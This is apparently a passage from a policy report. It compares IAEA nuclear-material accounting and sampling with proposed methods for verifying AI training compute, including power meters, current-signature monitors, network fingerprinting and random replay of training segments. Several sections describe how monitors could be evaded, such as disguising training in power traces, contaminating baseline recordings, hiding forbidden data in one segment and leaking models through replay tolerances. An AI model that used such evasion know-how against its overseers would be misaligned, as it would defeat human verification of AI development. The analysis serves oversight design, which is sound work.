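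The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state has already built and tested everything else the bomb requires. Inspectors should detect a diversion within about the conversion time, since a later alarm would come after the state had finished the components. The inspection criteria that the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995 set timeliness goals of one month for plutonium and high-enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for those materials inside it, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency now plans its inspections state by state, with targets such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

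Critics have attacked both benchmarks. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* presents the argument of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the significant quantities are about eight times too high. On that view, 1 kg of plutonium would be a significant quantity. On timeliness, a 2017 book on safeguards from FDD, a Washington research institute, notes that most balance periods last a year and that the agency in practice gives more weight to its quantity goal. A yearly balance cannot meet a one-month timeliness goal by itself.

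### What a 1 per cent error can hide

Material accounting cannot meet the quantity goal at a large plant. For example, a reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a standard deviation of material unaccounted for (σ_MUF) of 1 per cent of that, or 80 kg. If the inspector wants an honest plant to trigger a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, and MUF is normally distributed, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.

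Now suppose that someone has removed exactly 132 kg. The measured MUF will fall above or below the threshold with equal probability, so the inspector has only a 50 per cent chance of noticing. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss that the balance can reliably detect is therefore

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

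or 33 significant quantities. The loss of a single significant quantity would raise an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing.

The inspector could lower the threshold, but would then accuse honest plants more often. Better measurement would help, but detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would require a σ_MUF of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the throughput. This is difficult because the measurement error grows with throughput while the 8 kg stays fixed. At a plant with a tenth of the throughput and the same 1 per cent error, the inspector could reliably detect a loss of about 26 kg.

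### Seals, cameras and the dispute over large plants

More frequent balances reduce the amount that can disappear unnoticed between one balance and the next. If the same plant closes its books every month, each balance covers about 667 kg, and a 1 per cent error is 6.7 kg. The smallest detectable loss within a month falls to about 22 kg, or just under three significant quantities. These figures ignore the error in measuring the stock inside the plant. The operator now has to measure that stock twelve times a year, often while the process is running. Near-real-time accountancy, the most developed version of this approach, requires the operator to keep detailed, almost current data for each item and to estimate the contents of each piece of equipment, with a stated uncertainty.

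Monthly balances help less against slow theft. A badly calibrated instrument that reads 1 per cent high in January will probably read 1 per cent high in February. Such errors add up instead of cancelling out, and after a year the total uncertainty can be close to 80 kg again.

Seals and cameras provide evidence that does not depend on this arithmetic. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they can reuse that measurement for as long as the seal is intact, without adding a new measurement error. Cameras and monitors can cover the routes by which material could leave the area unmeasured. Someone diverting material would then have to evade the equipment as well as keep the loss within the measurement error of the balance. But an unbroken seal on a door shows only that nobody used that door, not how much plutonium is in the tanks behind it.

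The dispute over large plants is about how much other evidence can make up for the weakness of material accounting. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that safeguards still depend on the agency's ability to verify that nobody has diverted material from declared plants. It describes the plutonium passing through commercial reprocessing plants as an attractive target for anyone seeking a small secret stock of bombs, and it would forbid such plants unless there were highly credible assurances about detection. The IAEA combines accounting with seals, surveillance and visits, and judges the state as a whole. That is a reasonable way to address a clumsy or hurried diversion, but the arithmetic supports the critics' doubt that accounting alone could reveal the loss of one bomb's worth of material.

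### Balancing the books of a data centre

Baker and colleagues (2025) consider chips the AI input best suited to this kind of accounting. High-end AI chips have few other uses, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, while electricity and water have many other uses.

The term "compute accounting" first meant estimating how much computation a customer had used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes that cloud companies report such figures to the American government twice a year, gives the usual formula:

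operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them for a year at 40 per cent utilisation. The chips perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

According to Baker and colleagues, the inspector must also show that declared uses account for a high fraction of the total, so that too little remains for a large secret project. If declared uses account for 95 per cent of the total in the example above, the other 5 per cent is about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than half of a training run at the 10^26 threshold above which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models.

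Compute accounting has the same problem as accounting at reprocessing plants, since the error grows with the size of the facility but the dangerous quantity does not. But compute accounting has no agreed significant quantity, and it would be hard to keep one fixed for long because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare total and declared use:

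- **Counting chip-hours.** The inspector measures how many hours the chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the servers. It then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work would have needed if the developer had run it efficiently.
- **Estimating operations from measurements.** The inspector uses power draw and other readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed, then compares the result with the number that the declared work required.
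- **Matching physical signatures.** The inspector checks that the chips' power use or data traffic over time has the pattern to be expected from the declared work.

Counting chip-hours is the simplest of these, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, but it requires a good estimate of utilisation, which ranges from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the task, hardware and software. In the example, the chips were active for 876 million hours. If the inspector assumes that a skilled developer would have reached 50 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for only 701 million of those hours, and an honest developer that reached 40 per cent has to explain the missing fifth. If the inspector instead assumes 40 per cent and the developer reached 50 per cent, the declared work appears to account for all the hours, even though a fifth of them were available for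 undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by assuming a utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and by helping less efficient developers reach it. That might mean teaching a rival to use its chips better. The rival might pay for this help, since greater efficiency would lower its power bills.

A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling, networking and other equipment. A meter on each chip would be more accurate, though installing thousands of them might require redesigned servers. Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice of scale, and the standard safeguards agreement ties the size of a material balance area to how accurately the operator can close the balance.

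Scientific computing needs to be accounted for separately. A developer could move it to ordinary processors, or the two sides could agree on a way to verify it or to classify it as non-AI work.

### When the same operation counts twice

During training, a chip calculates many intermediate results that it will need again later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. This recalculation uses chip time but doesn't add to the usual measure of a run's size, which counts each necessary operation once.

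Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 operations, excluding recomputation, but its chips have performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations may be innocent recomputation or another job. A correct declaration and a correct measurement can therefore differ by 50 per cent, and a more accurate meter would not resolve the discrepancy.

An agreement could cap the ratio of operations performed to operations a run needs. The inspector would then count extra operations up to the cap as recomputation and treat any beyond it as unexplained. The strictest cap would ban recomputation, but Baker and colleagues expect a ban to make training substantially less efficient. Recomputation is a much smaller problem for running a finished model, which normally involves none. Replaying segments of the declared run could also show how much the developer's software recomputes, if the developer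 has supplied the original code.

### How much a power meter can settle

The second of the three methods depends on converting energy into operations, and researchers have now measured how badly that can go. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an inspector could not rule out from the total energy a chip used. Their energy limit can be written as

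hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, and r_hidden is the lowest possible energy cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. This limit corresponds to the 264 kg in the plutonium example, but it comes from worst cases rather than a probability distribution.

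The range of r was wide. On an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, an operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers and partly on their values. Even when the inspector knew the precision of the declared work, the energy per operation could vary by a factor of two. In the worst case, an inspector relying on the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured at the declared precision, and chips run faster at a lower one. Real jobs may never reach this upper limit, but the team also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, and in one pair the work differed by 0.41 of capacity.

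If the inspector can re-run the declared work on its own chips, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if the inspector may assume that hidden work uses at least as much energy as the useful AI work that the team measured, and to 0.059 with a tighter estimate of the chip's idle power. But re-running helps this much only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing that from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1.

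These numbers make a 5 per cent gap look optimistic. In the example of 100,000 chips, 5 per cent of the work done is only 2 per cent of what the chips could have done at full speed. A limit of 0.059 would be about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, three times the gap in the example, and 0.41 would be about 1.3 × 10^27, as much as all the declared work. This scaling is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips of one model and give no limit for a whole facility.

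An inspector can learn more from a meter by looking at how the power changes over time. Training usually alternates about once a second between heavy calculation, when power is high, and communication between chips, when it drops. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated data, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and it needed only two readings a second. The strongest disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computation required by 93 to 267 per cent.

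The result is encouraging, but the traces came from a mathematical model of a data centre, not a real one. The detector can suggest that training took place during unexplained hours, but unlike accounting, it cannot indicate how many operations the training involved. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

### Recognising the declared work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the signature method on real hardware by clamping a current probe around a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, a newer AI chip, and recording 23.4 hours of activity at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was idling and two stages of running a language model (reading a prompt and generating an answer), and training was forbidden.

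The monitor learned only from recordings of the declared work, so the inspector did not have to foresee how a developer might disguise training. It scored each five-second stretch of current by how much it differed from the declared work. The threshold was the score that 5 per cent of stretches in a separate recording of declared work exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive stretches were over the threshold, so a single odd reading could not trigger one.

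With good baseline recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Almost all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor was tested on declared use of the model for less than half an hour. It raised no false alarms in that time, but so short a test is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. An inspectorate would need a way to combine the readings before sending anyone to investigate.

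An alarm shows that the chip did something unlike the declared work, but not that it trained a model. Undeclared scientific work, for example, kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which calls for an explanation before anyone concludes that a state has broken the rules.

The monitor's main weakness is its baseline recordings. If they leave out a type of declared work, the failure is obvious. When idling was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle. If training gets into the recording that sets the alarm threshold, the threshold rises until the monitor treats training as normal. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to a recording of 340, and the monitor stopped detecting the hardest case of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the inspector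 would have seen nothing wrong. The monitor also missed hidden training when the contamination was in the other recording, from which it learned what declared work looks like.

An honest mistake could do the same damage. When the learning recording left out idling but the threshold recording included it, the monitor missed all 188 periods of training and raised no alarms on declared work.

Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the baseline recording and spread it over several days. With a baseline from one short session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of declared work on other days. Inspectors should also occasionally run known training to check that the monitor reacts, as a nuclear laboratory tests its instruments on samples of known composition. But the test has to resemble the hardest cases, because the monitor with the contaminated threshold still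 flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary, undisguised training.

The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing demand, and the baseline would have to include each type of declared work. Kimpson also did not test an opponent who studied the monitor and adapted to it.

### Fingerprints of the network traffic

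Nuclear inspectors take many of their measurements where material crosses the boundary of a balance area. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for data. Devices on every link between a cluster of chips and the outside world would compute hashes of all the information going in or out and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer would keep the data.

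Later, the inspector could pick some of the hashes and require the developer to deliver the matching data to a secure facility for replay. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, regardless of the amount of traffic.

Most of the design deals with the two sides' distrust of each other. The developer fears that the device will leak data to the inspector, so a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the inspector receives. The inspector fears that the developer will hide messages in technical details of the traffic, such as its timing, so the device standardises these details before the traffic leaves. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs. As a result, neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

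The aim is to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building. A developer might still run an undeclared job, but would struggle to get the finished model out. That could usefully back up compute accounting, since an imprecise balance matters less if nobody can use a model trained in the unexplained hours.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, and they assume that physical monitoring has ruled out every other way for information to leave. They also identify a large remaining leak, because the small differences that an inspector has to tolerate in a replay could carry hidden information. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full load, the worst case is about 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact replay would shrink this leak.

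### Computation leaves no stock

The material balance works because plutonium persists. If a laboratory makes a bad measurement, the operator can often weigh the material again later. If a camera fails, inspectors can re-measure the stock it covered. Stolen material stays missing from the stock, so a better stocktaking may reveal the shortage months later.

A chip-hour is gone as soon as it has passed. A chip that trained a secret model last Tuesday looks the same today as one that stood idle. The balance for a data centre therefore has no opening or closing stock of computation:

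unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − idle chip-hours − declared chip-hours

Inspectors can recount the chips at any time, and they can replay segments of a declared run if the developer has kept its checkpoints. But they cannot measure how hard the chips worked in the past, so they have to rely on meter readings, logs and hashes made at the time. The trained model remains, but it fits on a few disks, and copying it leaves no shortage. Small amounts of secret work can also add up, because a developer can save a model and resume training it later.

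A gap in the records is more serious than it would be at a nuclear plant. An 18-day failure of the meters on the 100,000 chips would leave as much computation unexplained as a 5 per cent error over the whole year, and recounting the chips afterwards would not reduce that amount. The meters would therefore need backups, seals and independent power from the first day of the agreement. Inspectors would also need to learn of a failure within hours, while they could still install a replacement or ask the developer to switch off the affected chips.

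## How many items an inspector must check

Measuring a drum of plutonium powder and replaying a stretch of training both take time, so an inspector must decide how many of the declared items to check. The number depends mostly on what share of the items a violator would have to falsify, and much less on how many items there are.

### The chance of missing every false item

Suppose that a list has N items, of which d are false, and that the inspector draws n of them at random, never the same one twice. The inspector misses the violation only if none of the d false items is in the sample. The first false item stays out of the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the n sampled items lie among the other N − 1, so the second false item stays out with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on:

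P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

With ten items, two of them false, and five checks, the chance of a miss is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22 per cent.

Every factor after the first is slightly smaller than the first. Using the first factor d times therefore overstates the chance of a miss a little (25 per cent in the small example), but gives a much simpler expression:

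P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

The inspector sets this equal to β, the chance of a miss that it is willing to accept, and solves for n. The result is the basic formula in the IAEA's safeguards glossary:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

The approximation can call for more checks than necessary, but never too few. Krieger and Burr showed in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards.

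### From a significant quantity to a number of items

The inspector derives d from the significant quantity. A state that wants M kilograms of material from containers holding x kilograms each will empty as few containers as it can, because every false entry is another chance of being caught. The inspector therefore assumes d is M/x, rounded up.

A statistics manual by the IAEA (1982) gives the example of a store of 360 containers of mixed uranium and plutonium powder, each with 0.375 kg of plutonium. To collect 8 kg of plutonium, a state would have to empty 22 containers. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of those 22, the formula gives a sample of 46. (The manual gets 48 because it doesn't round the number of emptied containers up from 21.3 to 22; the exact answer is 45.) If each container held 2 kg of plutonium, the state would need to empty only four, and the inspector would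 have to check 190 of the 360.

The agency sometimes aims for less than 95 per cent. Its glossary lists three common detection probabilities, 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which in the first store would require checking 4, 12 and 36 containers. The first few checks raise the chance of detection far more than later ones do, and going from 90 to 95 per cent takes ten more.

A state does not improve its chances by splitting the material it takes between two stores so that neither loses a full significant quantity. If the inspector sizes each sample as though all of M would come from that store, and the state takes only half of M from each, the chance of a miss in each store rises from β to the square root of β. But the state must escape detection in both stores, and the chance of that is the product of the two square roots, which is β. The IAEA's manual divides a theft of 1,500 kg of uranium among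 seven groups of items in three different ways, and the chance of missing it altogether stays between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent.

The formula assumes that all items in a group hold the same amount, but real containers vary. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines a state that exploits this by emptying the fullest containers. The state then needs to empty fewer than M/x containers, so the inspector's sample is too small.

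### Gross, partial and small defects

The reasoning so far assumes that checking a false item always exposes it. In practice, the inspector must both select a false item and recognise it as false, and the IAEA calculates the two probabilities separately. If a violator takes a little material from many containers instead of everything from a few, the inspector is more likely to select a false item but less likely to recognise it, because a quick test may not show that anything is missing.

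The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing; in a partial defect, some fraction remains; and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. Each needs its own test, because an instrument accurate enough to find bias defects is too slow to use on every item sampled for gross defects.

The 1982 manual's example is a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium. The goal is again to detect the loss of 1,500 kg, which is one significant quantity at 5 per cent enrichment. A thief who takes whole items needs 75 of them, and the inspector must check 470. But each check can be very crude. Tipping a container to feel whether its weight is roughly right may be enough.

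If the crude instrument cannot reliably detect a shortfall of less than 20 per cent, the thief can take just under 4 kg from each of about 375 items and pass every crude test. But with so many items short of material, the inspector needs only 96 checks with a better instrument. The plan therefore combines many crude tests with a smaller number using the better instrument.

At the other extreme, the thief could take 125 grams from each of the 12,000 items, about 0.6 per cent of the contents. Any item the inspectors select would then be false, but recognising it as false would be very hard. According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure radiation from outside the container have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 per cent, and laboratory analysis of a sample from inside it has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 per cent. A shortage of 0.6 per cent in one container could easily be a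 measurement error, so inspectors average the differences between the operator's figures and their own across all the items they check. Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones, which limits how small a theft inspectors can detect this way, however many items they measure.

### Sampling the segments of a training run

The same formula applies to the replay of a declared training run, with segments in place of containers. For a run of 10,000 segments, it gives approximately these numbers:

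| False segments | Replays for 50% detection | Replays for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 670 | 2,590 |
| 100 | 70 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 30 |

If the developer has falsified 1 per cent of the run, 295 replays are enough, and they take about 3 per cent of the original computation. That overhead is probably tolerable, since Shavit expected developers to accept 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent. Sampling is good at catching violations spread over a run, but it is almost useless against those confined to a few steps, because the inspector has to repeat nearly the whole run if only one segment was falsified.

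If a given share of segments is false, the number of replays needed hardly depends on how many segments the developer divides the run into. With 100,000 segments, 1,000 of them false, the inspector needs 300 replays instead of the 295 needed with 10,000 segments, and each replay is a tenth as long. Shorter replays matter because the trusted cluster is small. In the earlier example of a 90-day run on 50,000 chips and a cluster of 500, 295 replays out of 10,000 segments would keep the cluster busy for almost nine months. With 100,000 segments, the same assurance would take 27 days. But the developer would have to save a 12-terabyte checkpoint every 78 seconds and store 1,200 petabytes in total, ten times as much as with 10,000 segments.

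An agreement would also have to specify where the segments begin and end. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) pointed out that a party may tamper with the collection from which the inspector draws, and this is easy to do with a training transcript. A developer could cut its honest work into 9,999 short segments and put all the false work into one long one. The list would still have 10,000 entries, but 295 draws would find the false one only 3 per cent of the time. The agreement could prevent this by requiring every segment to contain the same amount of computation, or by having the inspector pick random moments in the run rather than random entries on the list.

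Defects in a transcript also vary in size. A developer might invent a whole segment, replace some of its data, or make changes so small that the replayed weights stay within the tolerance. If a replay has only a 50 per cent chance of exposing a false segment, the inspector needs about 590 replays instead of 295. If that chance is 1 per cent, replaying all 10,000 segments would expose at least one of 100 false ones only 63 per cent of the time.

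Replaying more segments would help little in that last case, just as checking more containers would help little when 125 grams is missing from every one. An inspector could instead do as nuclear inspectors do and examine the differences between declared and replayed weights over many segments together. Rounding errors should mostly cancel out, while deliberate changes would tend to push the model in a consistent direction. It is unknown whether this would work against a forger who expects it. A cluster whose chips round slightly differently from the developer's could also produce a consistent difference without any deliberate changes.

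### Rules on amounts and rules on content

A limit on total computation suits sampling fairly well, even though a large violation need not produce many false segments. Suppose an agreement caps a run at 10^26 operations and the developer uses 1.2 × 10^26. The developer has to hide work equal to 2,000 of its 10,000 declared segments, but it could leave that work out of the transcript instead of writing 2,000 false segments. The declared run would then contain a single false segment, in which the weights supposedly changed as much in a few minutes as they really did over weeks.

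A jump like that would usually stand out without any replay. Shavit suggests that developers might have to disclose the distance between successive checkpoints to help the inspector decide where to look, and one unusually large distance among 10,000 small ones would be an obvious place to check. The developer could invent intermediate checkpoints to smooth out the jump. But each one creates another false segment, and if the jump is spread over 100 segments, a random sample of 295 will probably include at least one of them. The hidden work would also have left snapshots on thousands of chips, and none of those snapshots would match the transcript.

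The same is true of rules on the mix of training methods. Shavit mentions that an inspector could check the fraction of steps that use reinforcement learning. A developer would have to falsify hundreds of segments to misstate that fraction by a few percentage points.

A ban on particular data is much harder to verify. In a run that uses 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each of the 10,000 segments covers 2 billion tokens, or about 20,000 books. A large collection of code for cyberattacks would easily fit into one segment, and the weights would change no more than usual. The developer could then list harmless text in its place. Searching all the declared data takes far less computation than replaying the training, but it would find nothing because the forbidden data are not there. Only a replay of that segment would reveal the substitution, and an inspector who replays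 295 segments has a 3 per cent chance of drawing it.

If a model had to be trained on the forbidden material repeatedly to learn from it, the violation would be spread across more of the training run and sampling would work better. But the developer could concentrate the material in a short final stage of training. Shavit's framework does not cover small training runs or later adjustment of existing models, though Shavit concedes that both can do serious harm.

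Negotiators could make a data rule easier to check by setting a numerical limit, such as allowing a type of data to make up at most 1 per cent of a run. The limit would serve as a significant quantity for data, and the inspector could calculate a sample size from it. No government is likely to accept such an allowance for instructions on building a biological weapon. The parties would then have to test what the finished model can do, which Shavit's scheme permits, and give up on proving what the developer trained it on.

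### Sampling the chips

Replay tests the runs that a developer has declared. To find a run that it has not declared, Shavit would sample the chips, and derives the number to inspect from reasoning close to the IAEA's:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- T_m is the length of that period in days, which is also how soon after the end of a run the inspector wants to catch it.
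- p is the probability of detection that the inspector wants.
- H is the size of the run in operations.
- a is the number of operations that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip logs per day.

A developer that wants to complete H operations in T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly drawn chip took part in the run with probability at least H/(aTC). The chip provides evidence only if it also logged a snapshot. Since snapshots come at random, a chip goes T_m days without one with probability e^(−f·T_m), which is 5 per cent for an average of one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period. Multiplying H/(aTC) by the probability of at least one snapshot, 1 − e^(−f·T_m), gives the minimum chance that a single draw finds evidence, and the logarithms convert this into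 the number of draws needed. The last factor accounts for the fact that a run lasting several monitoring periods must escape detection in several rounds of inspection.

A snapshot from early in a run is weak evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. The guarantee therefore applies only to runs that reach at least 2H. To catch a run at H, an inspector has to use H/2 in the equation in place of H.

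Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector would need to check each year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a year-long run within 30 days of its end. The chips are NVIDIA H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, and each performs 10^15 operations a second. GPT-3 and PaLM are real models from 2020 and 2022, and the other rows are for larger, projected models.

| Run | Operations | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million chips |
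|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | 58 |

The gap in the last row is there because 100,000 such chips would need four years to finish the run.

Developers cannot easily avoid detection by rearranging the work. If they use fewer chips for longer, each chip is exposed to more rounds of inspection, and Shavit found that the probability of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. If they use more chips for a shorter time, the probability rises. Several owners could evade an inspector who audits only one of them by each lending a small part of their chips to a joint run. To prevent this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single stock and sampling from that, which takes many more inspections.

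### How many inspectors

Shavit's staffing estimate uses this worldwide version. It assumes 10 million chips, more than five times the 2022 stock, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of about 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the IAEA in 2021.

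Both the stock of chips and the size of the runs have grown since. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a doubling time of about six months for the computation in leading training runs. At that rate, a developer that used 10^25 operations in 2023 would use about 6.4 × 10^26 three years later. The number of inspectors depends almost entirely on how the size of the run compares with the capacity of all the chips together, so it is easy to recalculate for other values. Shavit's assumed stock equals 30 million H100s:

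| World stock, in H100 equivalents | Runs of 10^25 operations | Runs of 10^26 | Runs of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 232 | 23 | 2 |
| 100 million | 770 | 77 | 8 |
| 300 million | 2,300 | 230 | 23 |

An inspectorate that looked only for the largest runs could therefore stay small even if the stock grew tenfold, but one that enforced a fixed threshold would have to grow. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and enforcing that threshold across 300 million H100 equivalents would take an inspectorate eight times the size of the IAEA's. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would cut the staff by a factor of ten. But because algorithms improve, a threshold that rises with the frontier gradually lets through models that the parties once considered dangerous.

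Checking 1,000 chips a year is a demanding target for one inspector, so this assumption also deserves some doubt. It means checking four or five chips every working day, which Shavit thinks is most realistic if owners ship them to a central site. The IAEA carried out just over 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, or about 11 for each of the 280 inspectors it had in 2021. The comparison is loose, because an IAEA visit involves much more than reading one chip.

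The estimate also excludes the follow-up work. An inspector cannot tell from a single snapshot whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the developer must produce a matching transcript for every sampled chip that has logged a snapshot. With 232,000 chips a year, most of these transcripts would belong to small, legal jobs.

The equation also assumes that chips log snapshots, which today's chips do not do. Ansari rates hardware that would prove what a chip has trained among the least mature of the available tools. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters, a related technology, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If snapshot logging took as long and work began now, inspectors could not rely on this kind of sampling before about 2032.

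### An opponent who knows the plan

All these formulas treat the violation as fixed, but a party that knows the inspection plan will adapt its violation to it. Mathematicians have analysed this contest as a game since the 1960s. In the version Dresher studied at RAND, an American research institute, the inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or earth tremors that might be nuclear tests. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) write in *Inspection games in arms control* that the best inspection scheme should ideally induce the other side to obey.

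Whether it does depends on what a violation is worth. Let G be the gain from a violation that nobody detects, L the loss if the inspector catches it, and P the probability of detection. On average, the violator can expect (1 − P)G − PL. If compliance is worth zero, the party does better to comply when

P × L > (1 − P) × G

*Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the same criterion: breaking the agreement should be worth less than keeping it. The IAEA's lowest level of detection, 20 per cent, deters only a party that would lose more than four times what it hoped to gain if caught. At 90 per cent, a loss of just over a ninth of the gain is enough. If a developer hides forbidden data in one segment out of 10,000 and faces 295 replays, the loss needed to deter it is about 33 times the gain. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from its secret model may not believe that any penalty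 would be that large.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 for combining maximum penalties with minimum effort at detection. As Spengler recounts, the political scientist George Tsebelis later showed that this argument holds only if the chance of detection stays fixed whatever the two sides do. An inspector who expects heavy penalties to deter cheating has a reason to save money by inspecting less, and the other side can work this out. A treaty that sets the rate of inspection in advance removes the inspector's temptation to cut back.

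An inspector with a fixed number of visits still has to decide when to use them. Dresher modeled this problem as a game, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends to repeated violations. The smallest interesting case of Dresher's game has two months and one inspection, and the inspected party can commit one violation. The party gains 1 if the violation goes undetected and loses 1 if the inspector visits in the same month. It can see whether the inspector has already visited.

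If the inspector always comes in the same month, the party can violate safely in the other and gain 1. Choosing the month by coin toss is better but still not the best strategy, because the party can wait to see whether the inspector comes in the first month. Half of the time, the inspector uses the only visit then, and the party can violate safely in the second month. The other half of the time, the party knows that the inspector is still to come and complies. Its average gain is 1/2.

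Let q be the probability that the inspector comes in the first month. A party that violates immediately gains (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, on average. A party that waits gains q on average. The inspector does best by making these gains equal, so q = 1/3 and the party's average gain is 1/3. The inspector should therefore hold the visit back two times out of three, because an unused inspection still deters. With a penalty of 8 instead of 1, q and the average gain are both 1/10.

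An inspector can deter violations better by announcing the inspection probabilities than by keeping them secret. If both sides choose in secret and play as well as they can, the party violates at some point with probability 5/9. If the inspector instead announces a first-month probability just above 1/3 and sticks to it, the party does better to wait and violates only if the inspector has already used the visit. This lowers the probability of a violation to about 1/3. Von Stengel finds the same in longer games, where once the inspector commits to a random schedule, the party complies as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this inspector leadership in *Inspection Games*. The inspector must still keep the date of each visit secret.

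An inspector of training runs can improve on all of these schedules by checking a committed transcript after the run has ended. In the two-month game, the inspector would wait until both months were over and then toss a coin to decide which one to examine. The party could no longer watch for the visit and violate afterwards. With a penalty of 1, its average gain would drop from 1/3 to zero, and with a penalty of 8, it would lose 3.5 on average.

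## Inspection quotas and how they were negotiated

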